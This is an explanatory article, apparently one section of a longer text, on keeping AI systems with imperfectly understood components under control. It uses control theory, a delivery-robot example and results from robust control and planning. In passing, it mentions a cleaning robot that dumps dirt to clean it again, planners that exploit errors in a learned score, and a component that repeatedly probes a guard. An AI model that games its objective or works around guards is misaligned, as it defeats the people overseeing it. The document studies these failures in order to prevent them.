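# Controlling AI systems whose components are approximate or not fully understood

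## What it means to control a system with imperfectly known parts

In engineering, controlling a system means keeping its behaviour within chosen limits by observing and correcting it, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems need control too, but engineers often build them from components whose behaviour nobody knows exactly. A component is any part with its own inputs and outputs, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images. Its output may be only roughly right, it may rely on an incomplete description of the world, and its builders may be unable to explain how it produces its output.

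These shortcomings matter because every correction depends on a prediction of how the system will respond. A driver who turns the steering wheel knows roughly how far the car should turn. If parts of the car respond in ways nobody predicted, the same correction may do too little, too much or something else.

### A delivery robot and its feedback loop

An imaginary robot carries groceries along city pavements. A neural network turns its camera images into a list of nearby objects and their distances. A map represents the neighbourhood as street corners joined by walkable segments. A second network, which the makers trained on dispatchers' ratings of past deliveries, scores each possible route. A language model, a network that produces text in response to text, turns the customer's message into an address and handling instructions.

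Some real robots have a similar mixture of parts. In The Robot Report, Avride, a maker of sidewalk robots, describes a robot whose onboard computers process sensor data for navigation, while a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) runs in the cloud and checks for unusual or sensitive situations.

The plant, or controlled system, is what control engineers call the thing they want to control. Here it is the robot's body, its load, and the pavement around it. The controller is whatever observes the plant and chooses corrections, here the software that sets speed and steering. Sensors, such as the camera and wheel counters, supply the observations. Actuators, here the motors and brakes, carry out the corrections.

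The state of the system is the set of facts at one moment that, together with later inputs, are enough to predict what happens next. For the robot, it includes its position, heading, speed and battery charge, as well as where the people nearby are and how fast they are walking. Yesterday's route is not part of the state unless it left a trace, such as a worn tyre.

In symbols, let xₜ be the state at time t, uₜ the command to the motors, and wₜ any outside disturbance, such as a gust of wind. Let yₜ be the sensor reading and vₜ the error in it. Then:

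xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ)

yₜ = h(xₜ) + vₜ

The controller computes uₜ from the readings so far. Because uₜ changes the next state, which changes the next reading, the robot's outputs affect its later inputs, forming a feedback loop. The function f describes how the robot and its surroundings actually behave. Nobody knows f completely, so designers work with a model of it, and the difference between the two is the model error.

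The robot's four components have different roles in this scheme. The camera network helps to estimate x from y. The map is part of the model of f. The route score ranks the futures that this model predicts, and the language model supplies the destination. An error in the camera network therefore produces a wrong position for the robot or its neighbours. An error in the language model can send the robot to the wrong house even if everything else works perfectly.

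Not all controllers use feedback. A control textbook from Pearson distinguishes open-loop control, in which the controller computes its action without measuring the output, from closed-loop or feedback control, in which it computes its action using that measurement. Suppose each turn of the robot's wheels covers 0.75 metres and the next corner is 30 metres away. An open-loop controller commands forty turns and stops. If the wheels slip on wet leaves, the robot ends up short of the corner because the controller doesn't measure how far it has travelled. A closed-loop controller measures the remaining distance and keeps the wheels turning until the robot reaches the corner.

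People can also be part of the controller. *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*, a news story about crashes in Chicago, describes how the companies Coco and Serve combine sensors and AI with remote human operators. *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets* (Jones, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Coco announced a model that runs without relying on remote drivers and can travel at up to 13 miles per hour on streets and bike lanes. Software then takes over part of the control that a person had, and at the higher speed it has less time to correct a mistake.

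The boundary between a controlled system and its controller is partly a matter of choice. The robot's steering software controls the wheels, but to an operator watching from an office, it is part of the system being controlled. For chatbots, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of an external filter that blocks questions about bioweapons. Engineers may count the filter either as part of the AI system or as a control placed around the language model. Both descriptions can be correct, but a claim that "the system" is safe means something different under each.

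### Approximate, abstracted and opaque components

"Imperfectly known" covers three different gaps in knowledge, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The camera network is an approximate component because its output differs from the right value by some error. If it outputs 4.0 metres for a lamp post that stands 3.6 metres away, the error is 0.4 metres. An engineer can find the true distance with a tape measure. Repeating this check on many images shows how large the errors usually are, at least for streets like those in the test.

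The map, by contrast, could cause trouble even if everything in it were true, because it is an abstracted component, one that works on a description with some detail left out. Suppose the map stores the length and width of each segment but no times of day, and a café on one segment puts its tables out at noon. The map describes that segment the same way at nine, when the pavement is open, and at twelve, when it is blocked, so a route planner that relies on the map alone can't treat the two cases differently. Some omission is necessary, since a map with every paving stone on it would be too slow to search, but it causes trouble when the omitted detail affects whether an action is safe.

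The language model that interprets orders is an opaque component. People know it mainly by its inputs and outputs because they do not understand its internal workings. For example, a customer might write "leave it next door, but not with the people who have the dog", and the model produces an instruction. The makers may be able to print every number inside the network and still be unable to explain why it chose a particular neighbour. A component can also be opaque because its vendor does not disclose how it works, but publishing those details would remove only that kind of opacity.

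Opacity and error can occur separately. The language model might interpret every order correctly for a year without anyone knowing how. A one-line formula for the remaining battery range might be badly wrong on cold days, even though any technician can read it.

A single component can also have all three gaps, as the robot's route score does. Suppose it gives a high rating to a route past a school at the hour when lessons end, and the robot gets stuck in a crowd of children. The score is approximate because the makers fitted it to a limited number of ratings. It is abstracted because its inputs are route length, slope and the number of road crossings, but not the time of day. It is opaque because it is a large network whose weights nobody can interpret. A dispatcher who looks only at the score cannot tell what went wrong. More ratings would reduce the error on ordinary routes, but they could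 not teach the network to account for the end of the school day, because its inputs omit the hour. Adding the hour would fix that omission, but the network would remain just as hard to interpret.

### How the question entered AI research

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, set out a form of this problem in about 2015 in *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*. The survey describes an AI agent as a network of distinct modules, each with limited abilities. These include sensors, actuators, a part that chooses actions, a part that learns and a critic that judges results. The survey proposes research into guarantees that such modules would be safe or unsafe "individually or in combination". Predicting exactly what a complex program will do generally takes as much computation as running it, so the survey proposes the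 weaker goal of showing that the behaviour will have certain properties, such as keeping particular quantities within bounds.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, published much of the same material as a journal article. They drafted it with input from a conference held that year, and it became the basis of an open letter that nearly 7,000 people signed. Like the survey, the article separates four ways in which a system can fall short:

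- **Verification** asks whether the builders built the system right. For the delivery robot this could be a proof that it never enters a crossing while the signal is red, provided the signal detector works.
- **Validity** asks whether they built the right system, since one that meets its formal requirements can still do harm.
- **Security** concerns deliberate manipulation, for instance by someone who holds up a printed sign to mislead the camera.
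- **Control** asks whether people can still fix the system once it is running and they discover that they built it wrong.

The first two are easy to confuse. Russell and colleagues describe a verification theorem as having the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even when the theorem is sound, the outcome can be bad because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement. They illustrate the second case with a robot vacuum cleaner that is meant to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. Imperfect components mostly affect whether φ is true, because φ includes assumptions such as "the signal detector works", and a learned detector works only some of the time.

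Russell and colleagues hoped that engineers could combine guarantees about individual components into guarantees about the whole system, based on how the components connect. They acknowledged that this was far off. The field had no formal algebra for defining and comparing such designs. For learned components, the available theory offered "probably approximately correct" bounds, under which the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Most of these bounds assumed simplified settings, such as examples drawn independently from one unchanging source, and even then a meaningful guarantee required prohibitively many examples. A robot that moves between neighbourhoods, and whose choices determine what its camera records, does not fit that assumption.

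Two years later, Richard Mallah surveyed the wider field in the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017). One entry, "Controlling Another Algorithm", adds a case that the earlier lists had not singled out. Mallah wrote that controlling a simple fixed algorithm is trivial, but that there was "extremely little research" on how one algorithm can control another that may be optimising for something else. The delivery company would face this problem if a scheduling program built to maximise punctuality had to direct robots whose planners each maximise the route score. A planner may respond to a tighter deadline with a high-scoring route that the scheduler's designers never considered.

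The landscape also covers opaque components, which it calls black boxes. An operator can learn something about them by varying the inputs and recording how the decision changes. Another method it lists is to build a coarse abstraction of a neural network and verify that against safety constraints, which is easier than verifying the network. For the route score, engineers could reason about the simpler abstraction, but their conclusions would apply to the network only if the abstraction covered everything the network could do.

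Later work has taken up part of Mallah's question. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, analyse AI agents that sit inside a feedback loop and have authority over the controller. At the lowest of their five levels, the control law is fixed. At higher levels, an agent may adjust the controller's settings or switch between strategies, and at the top it builds new control architectures and objectives while the system runs. They find that giving an agent more authority creates more ways for the loop itself to change, including switches the agent triggers and delays its decisions cause. Earlier test results may therefore no longer apply to the current loop.

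### Definitions of control

Writers on AI control define the term in different ways. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024), published by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, gives the most procedural definition. It defines control as monitoring a system's output, comparing it with the expected output and taking corrective action when they differ. The controller is an authorised human or another external agent, so an AI system never counts as controlling itself.

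ISO/IEC then define controllability as the property that lets a controller intervene in a system. The system must be able to represent its state to the controller, and it must accept and execute instructions that change that state. The delivery robot meets both conditions if it transmits its position and status and stops on command. (Control theorists also use a narrower, mathematical definition, under which a system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can drive it from any state to any other in finite time.) The document recommends controllability particularly for AI techniques that are not fully explainable or whose behaviour cannot be verified.

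Both definitions are harder to apply when components are imperfect. A robot that transmits "path clear" because of a camera error has represented its state to the operator, but incorrectly. It is also hard to compare an output with the expected one when nobody has worked out what to expect, as with the order about the neighbours and the dog. ISO/IEC take a cautious approach to such doubt and class uncertain states as unsafe. Applied strictly, this rule could keep a robot with many opaque parts parked for much of the day.

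Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control much more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be a foregone conclusion, so nobody controls the sunrise. Being in control requires a working loop of sensing, decision and intervention, the ability to revise goals, enough capacity to deal with disturbances, and subsystems whose goals fit together. The paper goes beyond the engineering definitions because governments and schoolteachers can be in control without physical levers. Its definition suits questions about companies and societies, but is too broad for judging whether a particular robot will stay on the pavement. Under this definition, a grocer whose robots all fail remains in control of deliveries if he can still get every order out by van.

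Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) give a second definition, closer to engineering, in *Controllable AI*. They treat generative models, which include language models, as dynamical systems, each with a state that changes step by step. They informally define controllable AI as AI that reliably shows specified acceptable behaviours and consistently avoids undesirable ones. They count retraining as a form of feedback because it adjusts the model's weights in response to what the model did, but it is the slowest form. Because retraining also cannot account for circumstances that nobody listed in advance, they want a mechanism that monitors and corrects the model while it runs. They point to jet engines and chemical reactors, which engineers learned to control by measuring a few relevant quantities without fully analysing the machine. Researchers disagree about whether that precedent applies to AI.

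From here on, control means keeping a system's behaviour within chosen limits by observing and correcting it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses the term similarly, to mean monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed, often in a feedback loop. The controller may be a program, a person or an institution, and it may correct the system through a guard, a simpler and checked mechanism that can block a component's actions.

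Limits are easier to work with than expected outputs when the parts are imperfectly known. Nobody can list every acceptable reading of a customer's message, but a short program can check that the resulting address lies inside the delivery area. The states that the limits allow are called the safe set. For the robot, this might contain every state in which the robot is on a pavement or a permitted crossing and can stop before it reaches the nearest person. A controller can keep the robot inside the safe set at all times even if the limits are badly chosen. Whether the limits are the right ones is a question of what Russell and colleagues call validity.

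## How feedback can cancel a component's error or magnify it

A robot that keeps measuring its distance from a corner will reach it even when its wheels slip and its makers' model of the wheels is wrong. Feedback makes up for the error here, but in other cases it turns a small error into a growing one. Which effect occurs depends on how strongly the controller corrects, how old its measurements are and how wrong the model is. Engineers encountered both effects in telephone amplifiers a century ago, and much of what they learned applies to any feedback loop with a component that nobody can describe exactly.

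### Black's amplifier

Telephone signals fade along a cable, so early long-distance lines needed amplifiers at intervals. Their vacuum tubes distorted the voices they carried, and the amount of amplification drifted. *Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers* (Black, 1934) describes a system in which many telephone channels pass through many amplifiers, one after another, so each conversation picks up the faults of every amplifier.

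Harold Black, who worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, found a way to live with poor tubes. He built an amplifier with far more gain than the line required (gain is the size of the output divided by the size of the input) and then subtracted a small fraction of the output from the input. Call the gain of the tubes A, the fraction β, the input r and the output y. Then:

y = A(r − βy), which rearranges to y/r = A/(1 + Aβ)

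Suppose A is 10,000 and β is 0.01. The whole amplifier then has a gain of 10,000/101, or 99.0. If the tubes lose half their gain, A falls to 5,000 and the amplifier's gain becomes 5,000/51, or 98.0. Halving the tubes' gain therefore lowers the amplifier's gain by only about 1%. When Aβ is large, the amplifier's gain is close to 1/β, here 100, and hardly depends on the tubes. Black gave up most of the tubes' gain to achieve this, since tubes that could multiply a signal 10,000 times now multiply it about 100 times.

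Black sketched the design and its equations on a blank page of The New York Times and had a witness sign it at work, according to IEEE Cincinnati's *Scanning the Past*. By December 1927 he had demonstrated a large reduction in distortion. In 1930 and 1931 engineers tested a nine-channel system with about 70 repeaters, the amplifiers along a line, near Morristown, New Jersey. Small faults compound over a chain that long. If the gain of each of 70 amplifiers were 5% too low, a signal would arrive at less than 3% of its intended strength without feedback, and at 96% with feedback and the values of A and β above.

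Feedback does not correct an error in β, however. If β is 0.011 instead of 0.01, the gain drops from 99.0 to 90.1, so almost all of the 10% error reaches the output. Black could accept this because the parts that set β are much steadier than vacuum tubes. In the delivery robot, a neural network often does the measuring. If the camera network outputs 4.0 metres when a lamp post is 3.6 metres away, a controller that holds the reading at 4.0 metres will hold the robot at 3.6 metres, and stronger corrections will only keep it closer to that wrong distance.

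The formula gives the value at which the amplifier settles, if it settles. Black's paper also explains how to avoid "singing", when an amplifier keeps oscillating on its own. Friedland reports in *Introduction to stabilized feed-back amplifiers* that Black turned to his colleague Harry Nyquist to better understand the mechanism, and that Nyquist responded with the paper "Regeneration Theory". Engineers still use Nyquist's test to predict whether a loop will sing.

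### Corrections that overshoot

A much simpler loop is enough to show how the trouble starts. Suppose the delivery robot has drifted x centimetres from the middle of the pavement. Once per step, its controller measures x and commands a correction of k·x in the opposite direction, where k is the strength that the designer chose. The wheels don't carry out the command exactly. They move the robot b times as far as commanded, so:

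x(next) = x − b·k·x = (1 − b·k)·x

Each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − b·k. The deviation shrinks toward zero only if this multiplier is between −1 and 1, so b·k must be between 0 and 2.

A designer who believes that b = 1 will naturally pick k = 1, because the robot then returns to the middle in a single step. But if new tyres or a lighter load have raised b to 2.2, the multiplier is −1.2. A robot that starts 10 centimetres to the right of the middle is 12 centimetres to the left after one step and 14.4 to the right after two. After ten steps it is 62 centimetres off, whereas with no correction it would have stayed 10 centimetres off.

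If the designer had chosen k = 0.5, the robot would have returned more slowly when b = 1, halving its deviation at each step, but the rule would have worked for any b above 0 and below 4.

| Real effect of a correction (b) | Multiplier with k = 1 | Multiplier with k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2.2 | −1.2 (grows) | −0.1 |
| 3 | −2 (grows) | −0.5 |
| 4.2 | −3.2 (grows) | −1.1 (grows) |
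| −0.2 | 1.2 (grows) | 1.1 (grows) |

In the last row, corrections push the robot the wrong way, and no positive k can fix this. The loop can therefore work even if the designer is badly wrong about the size of b, but the designer has to get its sign right.

### Old measurements

So far the controller has acted on the current deviation. If it takes one step to process the camera image, it acts on the previous deviation instead:

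x(next) = x − b·k·x(previous)

Suppose again that b = 1, exactly as the designer believed, and k = 1. From 10 centimetres, the deviation now runs 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 and so on. The robot never settles, even though the model of the wheels is perfect, because the controller is always correcting the deviation from one step before. It therefore keeps steering left after the robot has reached the middle.

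With one step of delay, b·k must lie between 0 and 1, half the earlier range. The cautious choice of k = 0.5, which worked for any b below 4, now works only for b below 2, so the robot with b = 2.2 swings out of control. With a delay of d steps, the upper limit on b·k is 2·cos(πd/(2d + 1)), which is 0.62 for two steps, 0.45 for three and 0.15 for ten.

Slow components are therefore a problem even when they are accurate. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) survey attempts to put language models into control systems and treat a model's response time as a delay of this kind. Physical control loops often run at millisecond intervals, whereas the language models in their framework revise their outputs every few seconds or minutes. Coco's new delivery robot, at its top speed of 13 miles per hour, covers almost 12 metres in two seconds. Du and Chan therefore have the language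 model adjust only goals and limits, while a fast conventional controller keeps the machine stable.

### Stability margins and the small-gain theorem

The range of b that a design can tolerate is an example of a stability margin. Engineers usually quote two margins. The gain margin is the factor by which corrections can be stronger than planned before deviations stop dying out. For the steering rule without delay, if the designer expects b = 1, the gain margin is 2 with k = 1 and 4 with k = 0.5. The phase margin is how much later a repeating disturbance can come back around the loop before the loop sustains it. It is measured as a share of the disturbance's cycle, with a full cycle equal to 360 degrees. *Control System Synthesis* (Kergus and Åström, 2020) gives the customary requirements as a gain margin above 5 decibels (a factor of about 1.8) and a phase margin above 45 degrees (an eighth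 of a cycle).

Passing both checks isn't always enough, because a real component may be somewhat stronger and somewhat later at the same time. Nyquist's method covers the combination by using one complex number, L(iω), to describe how much larger and how much later a wave of frequency ω returns after one trip round the loop. If L(iω) equals −1 at some frequency, the wave returns at its original size but upside down. The loop subtracts it, which is the same as adding a wave the right way up, so the oscillation never dies. FBSwiki's *Robust Performance*, the summary of a textbook chapter, defines the stability margin as the shortest distance from −1 to the curve that L(iω) traces over all frequencies. A stable loop stays stable as long as model error cannot move the curve that far and does not add an instability of its own.

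FBSwiki derives this condition from the small-gain theorem, which also applies to components far less regular than an amplifier. Take two components in a loop, each of them stable by itself. Define the gain of a component as the largest ratio of output size to input size over all possible inputs, measuring a signal's size by the square root of the sum of its squares over time. Call the two gains γ₁ and γ₂. The theorem states:

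if γ₁·γ₂ < 1, the loop is stable

If γ₁γ₂ is less than 1, a signal shrinks on each trip around the loop, so it cannot build up without limit. A signal of size 1 returns with a size of at most γ₁γ₂, then at most (γ₁γ₂)², and so on, so the total is at most 1/(1 − γ₁γ₂).

To use the theorem on an imperfectly known system, engineers treat the known part as the first component and the model error as the second. If the known part magnifies signals at most fourfold, the loop is stable for every stable error component with a gain below a quarter. Engineers don't need to know how the error component works internally, so the method seems well suited to an opaque network.

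The theorem can be conservative, though. In the steering rule, b can be written as 1 + δ, where δ is the designer's error. The known part has a gain of 1 whether k is 1 or 0.5, so the theorem guarantees stability when δ is between −1 and 1, which means b is between 0 and 2. That is the exact range for k = 1, but for k = 0.5 the system is stable for any b between 0 and 4. The theorem's guarantee is narrower because it depends only on the size of the error. The wheels would have no effect at δ = −1, so the theorem must also exclude δ = +1.

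### An optimal controller with no guaranteed margin

A mathematically optimal controller need not have a decent margin. By the 1970s, control engineers had a standard method for computing optimal controllers. They wrote down a linear model of the plant, penalized squared deviations and squared control effort, assumed Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, and solved for the controller with the lowest average penalty. The result, a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator, uses a Kalman filter to estimate the state from noisy measurements and a feedback rule to turn that estimate into a command.

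When sensors measure the entire state, no filter is needed and the optimal rule has guaranteed margins. Its phase margin is at least 60 degrees, and it remains stable if the corrections are stronger than planned by any factor, or weaker by up to half. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that no such margins are guaranteed once a filter is in the loop.

Doyle proved it with a single counterexample, a plant with two state variables, one input and one measurement. The input acts m times as strongly as the model says, so m = 1 means that the model is right. Let f be the gain of the feedback rule and d that of the filter. Stability requires, among other things, that

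1 + (1 − m)·d·f > 0, or equivalently m < 1 + 1/(d·f)

The designer's settings determine f and d. At modest settings both are about 4.2, and the loop becomes unstable if the input is 6% stronger than modelled. If the designer penalises deviations more heavily and assumes more noise in the plant, f and d grow. When both reach 102, an input 0.01% stronger than modelled is enough to make the loop unstable. Raising the settings further can make the margin arbitrarily small.

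Doyle pointed out that engineers often changed these settings hoping to make a controller less sensitive to error. The regulator is optimal for its model, but the calculation doesn't account for the model being wrong. Doyle advised testing the margins of each design. He also suggested adding fictitious noise while designing the filter, which later engineers developed into a systematic way to recover much of the lost margin.

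### Components that look alike until they are in a loop

A model and the real component can give nearly the same output for the same input, yet a controller designed for one may not work on the other. Frank (2018), in *Control Theory Tutorial*, retells two examples from a textbook by Karl Johan Åström and Richard Murray in which comparing outputs this way is misleading, in opposite directions.

In the first, component P₁ moves gradually to its final output, covering most of the way in a second or two. Component P₂ does the same but passes its output through two further lags of 0.025 seconds each. In symbols, where s stands for taking the rate of change:

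P₁ = 100/(s + 1)  and  P₂ = 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²)

When an engineer switches on a constant input, the outputs of P₁ and P₂ rise to 100 along curves that are hard to tell apart. The engineer then closes a feedback loop around each system, subtracting its output from the target and using the difference as its input. The loop around P₁ settles almost at once, but the one around P₂ oscillates more and more widely.

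The lags are negligible when the response takes seconds. But feedback makes P₁ respond about a hundred times faster, in roughly 0.01 seconds, and 0.025 seconds is a long delay on that timescale. If each lag had been 0.02 seconds, the loop would have settled.

The second pair is 100/(s + 1) and 100/(s − 1). Without a controller, the first component settles and the second grows exponentially, so their recordings look very different. In a feedback loop, both settle within a small fraction of a second, the first at 0.99 of the target and the second at 1.01.

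Frank uses these examples to motivate Glenn Vinnicombe's measure of distance, which compares components by how they behave under feedback. On its scale of 0 to 1, the pair that looked identical is 0.98 apart and the pair that looked unrelated is 0.02 apart. This discrepancy is a problem for learned components because developers mostly evaluate them as the engineer did, by feeding in recorded inputs and scoring the outputs. A camera network that scores as well as its predecessor but takes 25 milliseconds longer per image passes that test but may still destabilise a steering loop.

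An engineer who checks only the output of a feedback loop can miss that the loop is unstable. *Robustness analysis for unstructured uncertainty* gives an example with the plant (s − 1)/(s + 1) and the controller k(s + 1)/(s(s − 1)). Their product is k/s, so the output follows its target smoothly for any positive k. But the command that the controller sends to the plant contains a part that doubles about every 0.7 seconds, and the output stays smooth only because the plant blocks that part exactly. On a real robot, the output would follow its target only until a motor reached its limit.

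### Bode's limit

Even a loop with comfortable margins doesn't reduce every disturbance. If the pavement slopes so that it displaces the robot by 1 centimetre to the right, the steering rule with b = 1 and k = 1 removes this steady error after one step. But if the paving slabs tilt alternately left and right, displacing the robot by 1 centimetre each way, the correction for each slab takes effect on the next one, where it adds to the new displacement. The robot ends up 2 centimetres off at every slab, twice as far as without feedback. Reducing k to 0.5 lowers this to 1.33 centimetres, but the controller then takes longer to remove the steady error from a slope.

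Hendrik Bode, another engineer at Bell Laboratories, showed in the 1940s that a trade of this kind is unavoidable. Let S(iω) = 1/(1 + L(iω)) be the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω. It is the same quantity, 1/(1 + Aβ), that shrank the errors of Black's tubes. Values below 1 are an improvement and values above 1 make things worse. If the plant is stable and the loop stops responding at high enough frequencies, as physical loops do, then:

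∫₀^∞ ln|S(iω)| dω = 0

The logarithm is negative where feedback reduces error and positive where feedback magnifies it, and the two areas cancel exactly if the plant is stable by itself. If the plant is unstable by itself, like a broomstick balanced on a hand, the right-hand side becomes π times the sum of the rates at which its deviations grow, so the positive area is larger.

Stein (2003), the printed version of a 1989 lecture called *Respect the Unstable*, compares the control designer to a ditch digger who can move dirt but never get rid of it. Stein argues that all the dirt has to fit within a finite range of frequencies, because a designer can shape the loop only where the hardware behaves predictably. This rules out spreading the dirt over infinitely many high frequencies in a layer too thin to matter, which is possible in theory.

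Stein's main example is the X-29, a research aeroplane with forward-swept wings. At some speeds, without active control, any deviation of its nose from the intended angle doubles in about 0.12 seconds. Stein likens flying it by hand to balancing a stick one foot long. The aeroplane's frame bends and its computers take only 80 samples per second, so designers could count on predictable behaviour only up to about 40 radians per second, or six cycles per second. Given these figures and the desired performance, Bode's integral implies that the control system must amplify some disturbances by a factor of at least 1.75. It also implies that the best achievable phase margin is about 35 degrees, less than the 45 required by the military specification.

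Several teams had worked on the controls with automated design software, which obscured the limit until late in the project. None found an acceptable controller, and the aeroplane flew only because the authorities relaxed the specification.

An unstable plant can also go out of control if it deviates too far for its actuators to correct. An aeroplane's control surfaces, for example, can move only so far and so fast. In Stein's simulation of an X-29 controller, the aeroplane settled after small commands but went out of control after slightly larger ones, so a loop like this can pass any number of tests that use only small commands. Press reports blamed the same combination of unstable behaviour and limited surface speed for the crash of a Swedish Gripen fighter during a test flight in 1989.

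Bode's integral applies to linear loops, and a loop containing a neural network generally isn't linear. But the hardware still limits a learned controller, because a network can't make a frame stiffer or a sensor faster.

### A bound on the error

Robust control, the branch of engineering that grew out of these results from the late 1970s on, tries to establish before a system runs whether its controller will work despite uncertainty about the system. *Multivariable Robust Control* (Schuster, 2023) describes the method. Engineers first define an uncertainty set, a collection of plants that they believe contains the real one. They then check that the controller keeps every plant in the set stable, and finally that it performs well enough on every one. The set has to cover, among other things, unknown parameters, nonlinear behaviour that a linear model omits, deliberate simplification, and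 differences between the controller that engineers designed and the one they installed.

For the steering rule, the uncertainty set might be every b from 0.5 to 3. Any positive k below 2/3 then works, or any positive k below 1/3 if there is one step of delay. If the real b is 5, the guarantee does not apply.

The designer could avoid that risk by allowing for any b up to 100, but k would then have to be below 0.02. If b is really 1, the robot now needs about 34 steps to halve its deviation, and by then it may have met a lamp post. So a bound has to be both true and reasonably tight. (Adaptive control, which estimates quantities such as b while the system runs, is one way to tighten it.)

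For a motor, engineers can obtain such a bound from physics and measurements. A neural network seldom comes with one, and testing is a poor substitute. If the robot's camera network makes no large error on 10,000 test images, engineers can be 95% confident that it makes large errors on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 images of the same kind. At ten images per second, that could still mean up to about three large errors every 17 minutes on average. The test also gives no upper limit on the size of these errors.

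An upper bound on a neural network's gain is easy to compute, but it is usually too large to be useful. Each layer of a typical network multiplies its input by a matrix, whose gain is easy to compute, and the network's gain can't exceed the product of its layers' gains. With twenty layers of gain 2, that product is about one million, so the small-gain theorem would apply only if the rest of the loop had a gain below about one millionth. The network's true gain is probably far smaller, but computing it exactly is impractical for large networks.

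Language models raise a more basic difficulty, because it is often unclear what the size of an error would mean. Du and Chan treat a model's output as the ideal setting plus an error, and they assume a known limit on the probability of large errors. If the controller responds smoothly to its settings, a limited error in the setting causes a limited disturbance in the machine, which established theory can handle. They call this a design template rather than a theorem because the numbers have to be supplied for each application. They also report that surveys of language models in driving, networking and other physical systems all lack a bound on the model's error together with a stability analysis based on it.

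The assumption is easiest to accept when the output is a number, such as a speed. It fits poorly when a customer writes "not with the people who have the dog" and the model picks the wrong neighbour. The distance between the two front doors, which may be five metres, is a poor measure of how bad the mistake is. Researchers who apply feedback to a network's internal activations do work with numbers, but they too need to know how strongly their corrections act.

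Engineers can also impose a bound, for instance by capping every speed the language model requests at 2 metres per second. The theory can then use that limit, whatever happens inside the model. But the limit doesn't measure the model's accuracy, so the rest of the robot has to cope with any speed from 0 to 2 metres per second, at any moment and in any order.

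## What optimisation does to errors in a learned model or objective

The makers of the delivery robot can test its route score to measure the errors on an average route. But the planner compares many routes and takes the one with the highest score. A route can score highest because it is good or because the network scored it too high, so the scores of chosen routes tend to be too high even when the errors across all routes average to zero. The same happens when a planner tests actions in a learned model of the world and picks the plan with the best predicted outcome.

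### The optimiser's curse

Suppose the planner has 100 routes, all truly worth 5 points, and the score of each is 5 plus a random error with a standard error of 1. About two thirds of the errors are then smaller than 1 in size. The errors nearly cancel over all 100 routes, but the highest score is about 7.5 on average. The planner chooses the route with the highest score, so it predicts about 7.5 points for a route that earns the robot 5.

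James Smith and Robert Winkler, two decision analysts, named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006. It occurs even when the scores are unbiased, as long as the option with the highest score is chosen. On average, the chosen route looks about 1.5 points better than it is when there are 10 routes, 3.2 points better with 1,000 and 3.9 points better with 10,000. For n options with independent bell-curve errors of standard deviation σ, the average excess is at most σ√(2 ln n). The excess therefore grows slowly, but it keeps growing as the search considers more options. The same happens when a component repeatedly tries to get past a guard.

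Since all the routes are equally good, the robot loses nothing whichever one it takes. That changes if the company could also send a van, whose value it knows to be exactly 6. The planner will almost certainly score some route above 6, so it sends the robot and loses a point each time compared with sending the van.

The optimiser's curse is strongest when some scores are much less certain than others. If 50 of the routes have a standard error of 0.1 and the other 50 have a standard error of 1, the highest score almost always comes from the second group. A planner therefore tends to send the robot where its makers have tested the score least.

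If the routes differ in true value, part of the top-scoring route's lead is real. When true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring of 100 routes scores about 3.5 points above average, and its true value is about 1.8 above average. The robot does well to choose that route, but its makers should expect only about half of its measured lead.

### How far an error can carry into a plan

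A plan runs over many steps, and each step can introduce an error. Designers usually compare plans by their value, which is the sum of the rewards expected at every step, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is a little below 1. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the value can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), or 100.

Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved a result, known as the simulation lemma, that converts errors in a world model into errors in predicted value. Let P(s′) be the real probability that an action leads to state s′, and P̂(s′) the model's probability. Suppose that for every state and action the sum of |P̂(s′) − P(s′)| over all s′, called the ℓ₁ norm of the difference, is at most η. Suppose also that the model has the rewards right and that they lie between 0 and 1. Then for every policy, meaning every rule for choosing actions:

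|V̂ − V| ≤ γη / (2(1 − γ)²)

Here V is the policy's real value and V̂ is its value in the model. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because a wrong prediction at one step can affect all future value, and the other because the model can make a wrong prediction at every step.

The square makes long plans very sensitive to model errors. Suppose the robot earns 1 point per step while it works and has a 1% chance per step of breaking down for good. Its world model omits this risk and predicts a value of 100, but the real value is about 50. Here η is 0.02, and the lemma's bound on the error is 99, almost the entire range of possible values.

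A second bound, which Singh and Richard Yee published in 1994, covers a planner that knows exactly what each action does next but relies on estimates of how valuable the resulting states are. Suppose every estimate is within ε of the value under the best possible policy. The estimate for the state after the best action may be ε too low, and the estimate after another action ε too high. The planner can therefore give up as much as 2γε by taking the other action. It can repeat the mistake at every step, so the total loss is at most

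2γε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γε/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the loss can reach 1.98, or 198 times the error in any single estimate. This happens, for example, if the robot loses 0.0198 points for each step it waits and nothing for moving on. If the estimate for the waiting place is 0.01 too high and the estimate for the next place is 0.01 too low, the two actions look equally good. A robot that breaks the tie by waiting at every step loses 1.98 points in total, after discounting.

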